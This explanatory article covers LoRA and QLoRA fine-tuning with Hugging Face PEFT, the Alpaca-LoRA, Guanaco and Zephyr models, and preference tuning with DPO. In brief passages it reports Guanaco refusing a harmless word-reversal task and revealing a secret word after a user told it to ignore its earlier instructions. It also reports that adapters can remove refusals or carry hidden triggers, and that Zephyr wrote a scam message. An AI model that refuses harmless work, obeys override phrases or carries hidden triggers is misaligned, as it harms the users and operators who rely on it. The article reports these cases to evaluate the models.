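# LoRA adapters and the Hugging Face PEFT library in low-cost alignment fine-tuning of open models

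## How LoRA and QLoRA make fine-tuning cheap

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method for further training a large neural network without changing its existing weights, the numbers it learned in its original training. Instead, the user trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, which usually amounts to less than one percent of the model. Researchers at Microsoft introduced LoRA in 2021. In 2023, a group at the University of Washington introduced QLoRA, which combines LoRA with 4-bit storage of the original weights and made it possible to train models with tens of billions of weights on a single graphics card. Many people use both methods through PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning), an open-source library from Hugging Face, which also runs the Hub, a public site for sharing models.

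Since 2023, volunteers and small teams have used these tools to turn open language models, whose weights anyone can download, into chat assistants. The pretrained model they start from, called the base model, has only learned to continue text and may well follow a question with more questions. Two kinds of further training change that. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, trains the model on example prompts and the answers it should give. Preference tuning trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected).

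### The memory problem

The traditional way to do either is full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The graphics card (GPU) then has to hold each weight, its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error, and its optimizer state. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages of every weight's past gradients. Together, the gradients and optimizer states take more memory than the weights.

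PyTorch's *Finetune LLMs on your own consumer hardware* calculates the memory needed to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters. Each parameter takes 2 bytes for its value, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer's records. At 16 bytes per parameter, the total is 112 GB, not counting the intermediate results of each training step. The tutorial was written for a free cloud GPU with 16 GB of memory.

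*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory needed for full fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model at more than 780 GB. The PyTorch rule gives 1,040 GB because it counts 16 bytes per parameter, while the paper's conference slides count 12: 2 for the weight, 2 for the gradient and 8 for the optimizer. The other 4 bytes in PyTorch's sum match the 32-bit master copy of each weight that mixed-precision training commonly keeps so that small updates are not lost to rounding. At 12 bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 84 GB. In both counts, the model's weights take up only 2 bytes per parameter, and the remaining five sixths or seven eighths of the memory is needed only for training.

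### LoRA

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) based *LoRA* on earlier evidence that a pretrained model can learn a new task even when training can move its weights only within a small random subspace. They hypothesized that each weight matrix likewise needs only a simple change, so they restricted training to such changes.

Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning would add to it a matrix of changes with just as many entries. LoRA writes the change as a product of two thin matrices:

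W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The inner dimension r is the rank, typically between 8 and 64, and α is a constant set by the user. A compresses the layer's input to r numbers, and B expands them to the full width of the output. W stays frozen, and training changes only A and B.

The attention layers of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which many early projects used, contain 4096 × 4096 matrices with 16.8 million weights each. For one of these matrices, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 trained values, split equally between A and B, or one for every 128 frozen weights. The number of trained values grows in proportion to the rank and also increases with the number of matrices that receive an adapter. In Hugging Face's *Quicktour* for PEFT, rank-8 adapters on one matrix per layer of a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama have 524,288 trained values, or 0.04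 percent of the total.

Before the first step, Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so training starts from exactly the base model and departs from it gradually. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for B is proportional to A and the gradient for A is proportional to B. With a random A, B changes at the first step, and A starts to change once B is nonzero. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide, PEFT uses the same scheme by default, except that it draws A from a uniform distribution instead of the original paper's Gaussian one.

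The factor α/r makes it easier to change the rank. BA is a sum of r pieces, one for each column of B with its matching row of A, and at the first step every piece has the same expected size. Without the division by r, a rank-64 adapter would begin to move the model four times as fast as a rank-16 one, and the user would have to search for a new learning rate (the step size of training) after every change of rank. John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines found early learning curves so alike across ranks that they suspected a bug (*LoRA Without Regret*, 2025). In longer runs the best learning rate shifted, but by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. Changing α has roughly the same effect under Adam as changing the learning rate, so Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and did not tune it. Schulman and colleagues kept it at 32. PEFT also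 offers a variant that divides by the square root of r, intended to improve results at high ranks.

After training, the user can add (α/r)BA into W and store a single matrix of the original shape, so the merged model runs as fast as the base model. Older adapter designs slowed the model because they inserted extra layers, which the GPU had to process in sequence. When Hu and colleagues timed two of those designs on GPT-2 medium, with one short input at a time, inference took 21 and 30 percent longer. A merged model serves only one task, so answering requests for several tasks in the same batch requires keeping the adapters separate, which adds a little computation.

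On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. With rank 4 and adapters on only two of the attention matrices in each layer, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred fine-tuned versions would take about 354 GB of storage, including the base model they share, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

The arithmetic shrinks much less than the memory. Thinking Machines count the multiply-add operations for a square matrix with N rows and N columns, for each token of text:

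- The forward pass multiplies the input by W, which takes N² operations.
- The backward pass takes N² operations to carry the error signal through W to the layer below.
- Full fine-tuning takes another N² to compute the gradient of W itself, for a total of 3N².

LoRA drops only the last item. It still has to carry the error signal through W, because the adapters in earlier layers depend on it. A and B, with rank R, add 3NR operations each, so the total is 2N² + 6NR. For the 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16, this is 33.9 million operations against 50.3 million, or 67 percent. The count leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text and which LoRA does not reduce. The measured saving was somewhat smaller than a third. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per GPU with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, which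 is about a quarter less time per token. The memory saving helped volunteers far more than this speedup, which alone would hardly have brought them into the field.

### QLoRA

The 350 GB that remained for GPT-3 is the size of its 175 billion weights at 2 bytes each. LoRA had removed nearly everything except the frozen model, so any further large saving had to come from storing that model in fewer bits, which is called quantization. Until 2023, people used quantization mainly to run finished models. Training a quantized model directly tends to fail because a 4-bit number has only sixteen possible values, so small updates are lost to rounding. QLoRA avoids this problem by keeping the 4-bit weights frozen and training only an adapter in 16-bit precision.

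The first of QLoRA's three memory-saving techniques is a number format, 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4). Quantization splits the weights into blocks of 64 and divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, so that every result lies between −1 and 1. It then rounds each result to the nearest of sixteen fixed levels and stores the level's index, along with one divisor per block. For example, if the largest absolute value in a block is 0.08, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.25. The nearest level is 0.246, and multiplying it by 0.08 recovers a weight of about 0.0197. The blocks are small because an unusually large weight reduces the precision of the others in its block, which here number at most 63.

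NF4's distinguishing feature is where it places its sixteen levels. Pretrained weights mostly follow a normal distribution centered on zero, so evenly spaced levels would put too many of the sixteen in the sparse tails. Dettmers and colleagues instead used the quantiles of a normal distribution, so that each level is expected to represent an equal share of the weights. The steps between levels are about 0.08 to 0.09 wide next to zero and about 0.3 at the ends. When they tested the units of LLaMA 7B for normality, 7.5 percent failed, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance, so the normal distribution is a good approximation with some exceptions.

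The second technique, double quantization, reduces the memory used by the divisors. Storing one 32-bit divisor for every 64 weights adds 0.5 bits to each 4-bit weight. QLoRA quantizes the divisors to 8 bits each, in groups of 256 that share one 32-bit constant. This reduces the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight, which saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model.

The third technique, paged optimizers, handles brief peaks in memory use. A batch with an unusually long text can cause such a peak and crash a run that otherwise fits in memory. With paging, the optimizer states move to the computer's ordinary memory when the GPU runs out, then return when the update step needs them. Dettmers and colleagues needed this to train the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA on a 24 GB card. Their evidence on speed is thin. They found no slowdown for 65-billion-parameter models at a batch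 size of 16, but did not determine when paging would slow training.

Because GPUs do not multiply in NF4, the software converts a layer's weights from 4 bits to a 16-bit format each time the layer runs, forward or backward. It then does the multiplication at that precision and adds the adapter's contribution. QLoRA therefore needs less memory than LoRA but just as much arithmetic, plus the extra work of the conversions.

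The slides by Dettmers and colleagues set the three methods side by side, in bits per parameter of the base model:

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model weights | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Gradients | 16 | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |
| Optimizer state | 64 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Adapter weights | none | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |
| Stated total | 96 | 17.6 | 5.2 |
| Memory for a 70-billion-parameter model | 840 GB | 154 GB | 46 GB |

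The entries in the QLoRA column actually add up to 5.6 bits, which would make the total 49 GB, but the reduction is at least seventeenfold either way.

In one breakdown of QLoRA's memory use on LLaMA 7B, with one text per batch and an adapter about 0.2 percent of the model's size, the 4-bit base model takes 5,048 MB and the adapter weights take 26 MB. Four bits for each of 7 billion weights would be only 3,500 MB. At least part of the excess comes from the divisors and from parts kept at higher precision, such as the embedding table. The input gradients, the error signals that the backward pass carries from layer to layer, take 567 MB, or 18 MB per text with gradient checkpointing, which discards most intermediate results and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. This adds roughly one more forward pass to both full fine-tuning and LoRA, so LoRA's arithmetic rises from two thirds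 of full fine-tuning's towards three quarters.

The adapter's own gradients and optimizer states would add about 130 MB, at 10 bytes for each of its roughly 13 million values, which is small beside the base model. Shrinking the adapter therefore saves almost no memory, and a user can use a higher rank or put adapters on every layer, a choice that affects quality. Longer texts and larger batches use up the remaining memory. In PyTorch's demonstration with a 7-billion-parameter Llama, QLoRA needed about 7 GB for texts of 512 tokens and 10 GB for texts of 1,024, which still fits on the free 16 GB card.

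### What the PEFT library does

Few people write this code from scratch, and the usual setup combines four libraries. Transformers, Hugging Face's general model library, downloads and runs the base model. PEFT handles the adapter. Bitsandbytes, which grew out of Dettmers's research, compresses the model by replacing its ordinary linear layers with 8-bit or 4-bit ones, and it also provides memory-saving optimizers, according to Hugging Face's *Bitsandbytes* page. TRL supplies the training loops, including one for instruction tuning and one for direct preference optimization (DPO), the most common form of preference tuning with adapters.

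PEFT adds the adapters after the model is loaded and before training starts. The user writes a short configuration with the rank, α and the names of the layers to adapt. PEFT then wraps each of those layers, keeping the original frozen and adding a new trainable pair of matrices, A and B. By default it adapts only the query and value matrices of the attention blocks, as in the GPT-3 example. A setting called "all-linear" extends this to every linear layer, as in QLoRA.

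Hugging Face's *Quantization* guide lists the steps for a QLoRA run in order. The user loads a 4-bit model through Transformers and turns on NF4, double quantization and 16-bit computation with one line each. One PEFT function prepares the quantized model for training, and a second attaches the adapter. The result is then passed to a trainer like any other model. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration* guide for TRL describes a shorter procedure, in which the user passes the adapter configuration to any TRL trainer and the trainer attaches the adapter. The same few lines therefore work for both instruction tuning and preference tuning, with only the data and the loss changing.

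Because the base model never changes, switching off the adapter immediately restores the original model, without a second copy in memory. PEFT also needs to save only the adapter and a small configuration file. For OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, the adapter file is about 6 MB, while the full weights take about 700 MB. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* page explains that the configuration file records the base model's name, so anyone who downloads the two files can have Transformers fetch the right model and apply the adapter.

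## Instruction tuning with shared adapters: Alpaca-LoRA and Guanaco

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B fully fine-tuned on 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had generated nearly all of this data cheaply, but full fine-tuning of a model that size takes at least 84 GB of GPU memory. The same month, the developer tloen published *Alpaca-LoRA*, which followed the same method but trained an adapter instead of the full model.

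### Alpaca-LoRA

Alpaca-LoRA used bitsandbytes to load LLaMA and PEFT to attach the adapter. Training took less than five hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. The training script applied PEFT in a straightforward way, with the adapter settings near the top of the file. Its developer, tloen, had not tuned those settings.

The project's README describes the model's outputs as "comparable to the Stanford Alpaca model". It supports this with answers from Alpaca-LoRA, Alpaca and text-davinci-003 to eight prompts, but no benchmark results. On those eight prompts the description is fair. Alpaca-LoRA listed the ten Canadian provinces correctly, while the other two models added the three territories. It found five good rhymes for "shock", where Alpaca offered "cook" and "pop". Neither model wrote a correct program for printing the first ten Fibonacci numbers, as Alpaca-LoRA's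 prints only one number and Alpaca's prints eleven. Alpaca-LoRA and Alpaca both named Emmanuel Macron as the king of France, whereas text-davinci-003 answered that France is a republic. Eight answers are too few to show whether the adapter reduced quality, and they hardly support the README's other claim, that the model was similar in quality to text-davinci-003.

Alpaca-LoRA had more influence as a template. Because an adapter is a separate file, tloen could publish the trained weights without redistributing LLaMA, which Meta had released only to approved researchers. Users had to supply their own copy of the base model. Volunteers cleaned errors out of the Stanford data, and the training script soon used their version by default. The README links to 15 adapters for three sizes of LLaMA, including adapters for Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese, French, Thai and Korean, with the warning "download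 at own risk". The project also came with scripts that merge the adapter into LLaMA, for people who wanted to run the merged model in programs such as llama.cpp.

Tloen expected the next large improvement to come from better data and asked readers to support Open Assistant, a volunteer project collecting human-written conversations.

### Guanaco

Open Assistant's dataset, OASST1, contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers wrote the messages under rules that forbade using GPT models, and messages often have several ranked replies. In May 2023 Dettmers and colleagues used OASST1 to fine-tune LLaMA models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. They released the resulting family of chat models, Guanaco, with QLoRA.

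Guanaco was trained with ordinary supervised learning on 9,209 examples, selected by keeping only the top-ranked reply at each turn of a conversation. Human preferences therefore affected training only by determining which replies were kept. Preference tuning would also have used the lower-ranked replies.

The adapters had rank 64 and covered every linear layer. On the 7B model they had about 160 million trained parameters, or 2.4 percent of the model, which is large for an adapter. Each run took 1,875 steps of 16 conversations, a little more than three passes through the dataset. The 33B model trained in under 12 hours on a 24 GB consumer card, and the 65B model in 24 hours on a 48 GB professional card.

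To measure chat quality, Dettmers and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers from Guanaco and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) out of ten on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark. Guanaco 65B earned 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score and Guanaco 33B earned 97.8 percent, each with a 95 percent confidence interval of ±4.4 points. Both GPT models date from early 2023, so these results are now mainly of historical interest, but they were remarkable at the time for a one-day training run on a single GPU.

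The same method gave much worse results with other data. The 65B model scored 70.7 percent when fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset and 48.4 percent when fine-tuned on FLAN v2, a large collection of language tasks. Dettmers and colleagues compared eight datasets at 13B. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Dataset | Examples | Chat score (% of ChatGPT's) | MMLU (% correct) |
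|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 (Guanaco) | 9,209 | 90.4 | 46.4 |
| Alpaca | 51,942 | 69.4 | 47.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 62.5 | 44.6 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 240,670 | 60.5 | 48.1 |
| Chip2 | 210,289 | 59.5 | 41.6 |
| LongForm | 23,700 | 53.6 | 43.2 |
| Self-Instruct | 82,612 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| FLAN v2 | about 450,000 (sampled) | 47.0 | 51.4 |
| No fine-tuning | none | not tested | 46.9 |

Guanaco, trained on the smallest dataset, was the best chat model by 21 points. The model trained on FLAN v2 came last in chat but first on MMLU, where Guanaco scored slightly below the untuned base model. A good MMLU score is therefore a poor guide to chat quality, and Dettmers and colleagues concluded that a dataset's fit to the task matters more than its size. A separate experiment with three of the large datasets supports this conclusion. Tripling the data from 50,000 to 150,000 examples raised average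 MMLU accuracy only from 39.3 to 40.0 percent, while training on FLAN v2 instead of Chip2 raised it by almost ten points.

The runs also differed in maximum answer length. Training cut answers off at 128 tokens for Alpaca, FLAN v2 and several other datasets, but at 512 for OASST1. The grading criteria included "level of details", so models that had learned to write short answers were at a disadvantage. The limits cannot fully explain the gap in scores, because models trained on HH-RLHF and LongForm, with limits of 768 and 1,024 tokens, still scored far below Guanaco.

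Dettmers and colleagues also trained a model on HH-RLHF, a set of paired replies from the AI company Anthropic, with a human judgment of which is better. They used only the preferred replies, much as they had with OASST1, but the model scored 28 points below Guanaco. Keeping the replies that people prefer is therefore not enough if those replies are a poor match for the task.

The one comparison with a more elaborate method used the Open Assistant project's own 33B LLaMA, trained on OASST1 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. That model reached 94.9 percent, against 97.8 percent for Guanaco 33B. The confidence intervals overlap, and the two projects differed in more than the training method, so one can conclude only that RLHF showed no advantage on these 80 prompts.

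### Doubts about the Guanaco scores

Dettmers and colleagues were themselves skeptical of such numbers, and wrote in their abstract that current chatbot benchmarks were not trustworthy. One problem was that GPT-4 tended to give higher marks to whichever answer came first in its prompt. Guanaco 65B scored 101.9 percent when its answer came first and 96.7 percent when ChatGPT's did. The 99.3 percent figure is the average of the two. Weaker models were more sensitive to the order, with FLAN v2 at 13B dropping from 61.2 to 32.4 percent.

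The QLoRA researchers also suspected that scores out of ten mean different things in different situations, so they ran a second evaluation in which judges picked the better of two answers or declared a tie. Both GPT-4 and human raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the answers to the 80 prompts. The researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64 percent.

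Human raters and GPT-4 disagreed most about Guanaco 7B, the smallest model. Humans ranked it third of eight systems, with 1,010 points, and GPT-4 ranked it last, with 879. The human ratings put it only 13 points behind Guanaco 65B, which means the larger model would beat it about 52 percent of the time. By GPT-4's ratings, the larger model would win about 69 percent of the time. Either the human raters missed a real difference between the two models, or GPT-4 exaggerated a small one, and the experiment cannot show which.

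Agreement on individual prompts was weak too. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25 between GPT-4 and the human raters' majority vote, and only 0.42 among the humans. The researchers often disagreed when they compared Guanaco 65B with ChatGPT. GPT-4 also rated its own answers much more highly than people did, at 1,348 points against 1,176.

The choice of prompts also mattered. On a second set of prompts, 953 user messages from held-out OASST1 conversations, GPT-4 placed ChatGPT slightly ahead of both large Guanaco models. One would expect these prompts to favor Guanaco, whose training data came from the same source. Together, the results make it plausible that Guanaco 65B was close to ChatGPT on ordinary chat requests in 2023, but a figure as precise as 99.3 percent has little meaning.

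The safety evaluation was much more limited. Its only test was CrowS, which measures how likely a model is to produce socially biased sentences. Guanaco 65B averaged 43.5, compared with 66.6 for the base model (lower is better). This is encouraging, but Dettmers and colleagues did not know whether it would extend to other kinds of bias, and they did not measure how often the model complied with harmful requests.

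Their hand-picked examples suggest that Guanaco's refusals were erratic. It refused to reverse the words in a harmless sentence. Told to keep a word secret, it declined a direct request for the word, then revealed it when the user called the exchange a game and told it to ignore its earlier instructions. It also gave confident wrong answers to obscure questions, and called 1,833 (3 × 13 × 47) a prime number before factorizing it incorrectly, but it rejected one question's assumption that the earth was flat. The researchers looked for both failures and successes, so the examples don't show how common either was. The project's repository describes Guanaco as purely for research and warns of "problematic outputs".

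### Adapters on the Hub

Dettmers and colleagues released 32 adapters, one for each combination of the eight datasets and four model sizes. As with Alpaca-LoRA, users needed their own access to LLaMA.

The configuration file in an adapter repository records the base model's name, the rank, α and the layers to adapt. Most repositories also have a model card, which is a documentation page. Once the base model is in memory, Transformers can load several adapters onto it, switch between them and delete them, according to Hugging Face's documentation. vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving models to many users, can do the same at larger scale, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) lists both as supporting LoRA. At 2 bytes per value, a Guanaco 7B adapter takes about 320 MB and its base model 13.5 GB, so ten such adapters sharing one base model need about 17 GB, compared with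 135 GB for ten merged models.

People also merge several adapters into one base model to combine their skills. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, added four public adapters, for mathematics, code, medicine and general language tasks, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell from 70.7 to 60.3 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 62.8 to 44.5 percent on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Halving each adapter's contribution brought GSM8K back to 70.5 percent and HumanEval to 56.1. Each adapter had been trained with the rest of the model fixed, but merging at full strength also adds the other three adapters' changes in full.

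For the same reason, an adapter is useless without its exact base model. The product BA is a correction to one particular matrix W. If another base model has matrices of a different size, the adapter fails to load. If the sizes match, as they do for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the software can add the correction to the wrong weights without an error message.

When Aharon and colleagues added a Llama 3 adapter to their four-adapter merge on Llama 3.1, accuracy on GSM8K dropped by a further 23 points, from 61.5 percent in a rerun to 38.1 percent. They attribute the drop to the adapter having been trained on a different base model. But its total change to the weights was also nearly three times that of the largest of the other four, which may explain part of the drop. A user could easily have missed the problem, because on ten short prompts the adapter altered the model's next-word predictions no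 more than sound adapters did.

Such mix-ups are easy to make when choosing adapters by name. Aharon and colleagues searched the Hub for adapters for two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and randomly sampled 40 results for each. Of the 80 adapters, 62 loaded, and 41 of those had a different base model listed in their configuration. Among the Mistral adapters that loaded, 26 of 27 had a different base, mostly version 0.1 or 0.2. These adapters may work well on their own base models, so the result reflects the difficulty of searching more than the quality of the adapters. The check also required the names to match exactly, which could exclude an adapter trained on a renamed copy of the right model.

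Another 11 of the 62 barely changed the weights. They may have had little or no training before upload, since B starts at zero and an untrained adapter has no effect. Only six of the 80 passed both checks. Passing does not make an adapter safe, because neither check can detect an adapter trained to remove refusals or to misbehave on a hidden trigger.

Shared adapters are also less reusable than one might expect from their number. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, collected 958 user-uploaded adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and tested each on 62 tasks, using 100 examples per task to adjust the adapter's strength. Many improved on the base model, typically by 1 to 5 percent, but few did meaningfully better than a new adapter trained on the same 100 examples. Merging several uploaded adapters with the new one helped about as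 much as merging it with adapters filled with random numbers. Training is now cheap enough that a small, relevant dataset is usually more useful than someone else's adapter for a different task.

### Numbers and documentation

Liu and colleagues report hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters on the Hub. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models of all kinds, about half of them with fewer than 200 downloads. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) mapped a documented part of the Hub and found that most generative models there, including the overwhelming majority of Llama 3 versions, use adapters, while classification models almost always use full fine-tuning. Such counts probably miss many adapters that their makers merged into the base model before uploading.

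LoRA is by far the most common adapter method. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) examined 20,834 model cards that mention exactly one parameter-efficient method and found that 98.4 percent of them mention LoRA. The choice of base model has changed more than the choice of adapter method. In 2026, there were 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, 4.7 times as many as from Llama, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. The Qwen total includes full fine-tunes and compressed copies as well as adapters.

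Documentation has not kept up with this growth. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models on the Hub and found a model card for 67 percent of them. Derivative models nearly always have one, but on average it is about half as long as the parent's. About 30 percent of derivative models have cards labeled as automatically generated. This label appears only on fine-tuned models and adapters, so it probably comes from the training libraries, which fill in a template when they save the result.

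In about 15 percent of the pairs of parent and child models that Laufer and colleagues examined, the child had a different license, usually a more permissive one, and in some cases this may violate the original terms. Google's Gemma license, for example, restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same agreement. But its most common replacements were the Apache 2.0 and MIT licenses, which have no such conditions.

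## Preference tuning with adapters: DPO and the Zephyr recipe

Preference tuning learns from worse answers as well as good ones, whereas Alpaca-LoRA and Guanaco learned only by imitating good answers. The established method, RLHF, trains a separate reward model on comparisons between answers, then trains the language model with reinforcement learning, which requires it to generate text throughout the run. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) replaced both steps with a single loss on a fixed set of answer pairs, which made preference tuning about as simple to run as instruction tuning.

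### The DPO loss

DPO compares the model in training with a reference model, which is normally the same model as it stood after instruction tuning. For a prompt x and an answer y, let

Δ(y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for it. Δ is positive if training has made the answer more likely. It is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

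loss = −log σ(β[Δ(y_w) − Δ(y_l)])

Rafailov and colleagues call βΔ(y) the implicit reward of an answer y. The margin is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. The logistic function σ turns the margin into a probability between 0 and 1, which is the model's estimate of how likely a judge is to prefer the chosen answer.

At the start of training, the trained model and the reference are identical, so every Δ is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training then raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 nats and lowers the rejected one's by 5, the margin with β = 0.1 is 1 and the loss falls to 0.313. With β = 0.01, the same changes give a margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.644, and reaching 0.313 would take a gap of 100 nats. A low β therefore lets the model move much further from the reference before the loss levels off.

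DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.73 at a margin of −1. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

The formula comes from RLHF's own objective, which is to maximize the reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference. For any reward function r, the best model under this objective has a closed form:

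π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it is impractical because it is a sum over every possible answer. Solving the equation for r gives β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). But the last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the reward for one answer in a pair is subtracted from the reward for the other, and DPO therefore needs no reward model.

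The loss depends only on the difference between the two Δ values. Training can reduce it by making the chosen answer more likely, or by making both answers less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. According to Hugging Face's current *DPO Trainer* page for TRL, DPO typically works by making rejected answers less likely rather than making chosen ones more likely.

### The frozen weights as reference model

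Full fine-tuning overwrites the starting weights, so DPO normally needs a second copy of the model as the reference. For Mistral 7B, which has 7.24 billion parameters, a 16-bit copy takes 14.5 GB. Training an adapter leaves the starting weights unchanged, so the software can switch the adapter off, compute the reference probabilities, and switch it on again. TRL's DPO script therefore loads a separate reference model only if the user has not configured an adapter.

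Avoiding a second copy of the model saves memory but doesn't reduce computation, because each answer still has to pass through the reference model. It also saves less memory than LoRA saves on gradients and optimizer states. Full fine-tuning can avoid the second copy too. The answer pairs and the reference model never change, so TRL has an option to compute the reference probabilities once, before training.

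A complication arises when instruction tuning has itself produced an adapter, as in a recipe that uses QLoRA for both stages. If the user simply continues training that adapter, switching it off leaves the raw base model. DPO would then measure every change from a model that has never learned to chat. A 2024 edition of the *DPO Trainer* page gives three solutions:

- Load the whole model twice, each time with the instruction-tuning adapter. This works but wastes memory.
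- Merge the adapter into the base model and train a new adapter on top. Switching off the new adapter then gives the instruction-tuned model.
- Load the same adapter twice under different names, train one copy and keep the other as the reference. The extra memory is only about the size of the adapter.

For QLoRA, the page recommends converting the 4-bit weights back to higher precision before merging. The user must then either compress the merged model again or accept the higher memory use. In the current edition, the default reference is the model's state before DPO starts, even when the user continues training an existing adapter.

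Merging also changes which base model the finished adapter needs. The 2026 model card *dpo implicit reward*, for a small Qwen model, says that the reference must be the merged checkpoint, and its repository includes that checkpoint alongside the DPO adapter. By contrast, the metadata for one rerun of the Zephyr recipe lists the original Mistral 7B as the base, although training started from an instruction-tuned version. If the trainer merged the first adapter during training, anyone who loads the DPO adapter onto the original Mistral will lose the instruction tuning, probably without an error message.

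### Zephyr-7B-β

Zephyr-7B-β made DPO popular among developers of open models. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face described the model in *Zephyr* (October 2023). They fully fine-tuned Mistral 7B, without adapters, on 16 A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and a run typically took two to four hours. They had not tried LoRA but expected it to give similar results.

The instruction-tuning data came from UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model trained on all of it made capitalization mistakes and began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization and filtered the data down to about 200,000 conversations.

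For DPO, the Zephyr team used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four model-written answers each. GPT-4 had rated the answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, with no human annotation. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. Always rejecting the worst answer would have made the two answers in each pair easier to tell apart.

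Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4, compared with 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70B and 6.41 for Guanaco 65B. Mistral 7B scored 6.64 after instruction tuning alone, so only about a quarter of Zephyr's lead over Guanaco existed before DPO. Tunstall and colleagues compared four ways of training the model. The last column shows results on AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of text-davinci-003.

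| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| Instruction tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| Instruction tuning, then imitation of the chosen answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| Instruction tuning, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

Training Zephyr to imitate only the best answers, as Guanaco's developers did with OASST1, made it worse, while DPO on the same preference data improved its MT-Bench score. DPO's gain on AlpacaEval was well within the margin of error, although the final model, trained for three epochs (passes through the data), reached 90.6 percent. DPO without instruction tuning failed partly because the model never learned the chat format and filled its answers with stray formatting markers.

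GPT-4 rated the training answers and also graded both benchmarks, so the scores partly measure how well Zephyr learned GPT-4's preferences. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favors models trained on its outputs and models that give long, possibly wrong answers. They did not address safety. In one of their examples, Zephyr wrote a scam text message on request and added a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes.

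### The QLoRA version

Hugging Face released the training code on 10 November 2023 in *The Alignment Handbook*, a collection of scripts and configuration files for full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA. The QLoRA version of Zephyr comes from this project, and the commit history of the published adapter dates it to 9 January 2024. Like the original, it was trained first by instruction tuning on UltraChat and then by DPO on UltraFeedback.

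The handbook's *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β* differ from the paper because of two faults found after the release. The data company Argilla found that GPT-4 had given a few thousand UltraFeedback pairs the wrong preference label, and a bug in TRL's learning rate scheduler had ended instruction tuning early. With both corrected, the team found that one epoch of DPO at β = 0.01 performed comparably to the original three epochs at β = 0.1. The new β is a tenth of the lowest value that TRL's 2024 documentation calls typical.

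Full fine-tuning with these instructions takes eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, while the QLoRA commands start a single process on one GPU. But Hugging Face trained its published adapter on eight GPUs, which matters for the results.

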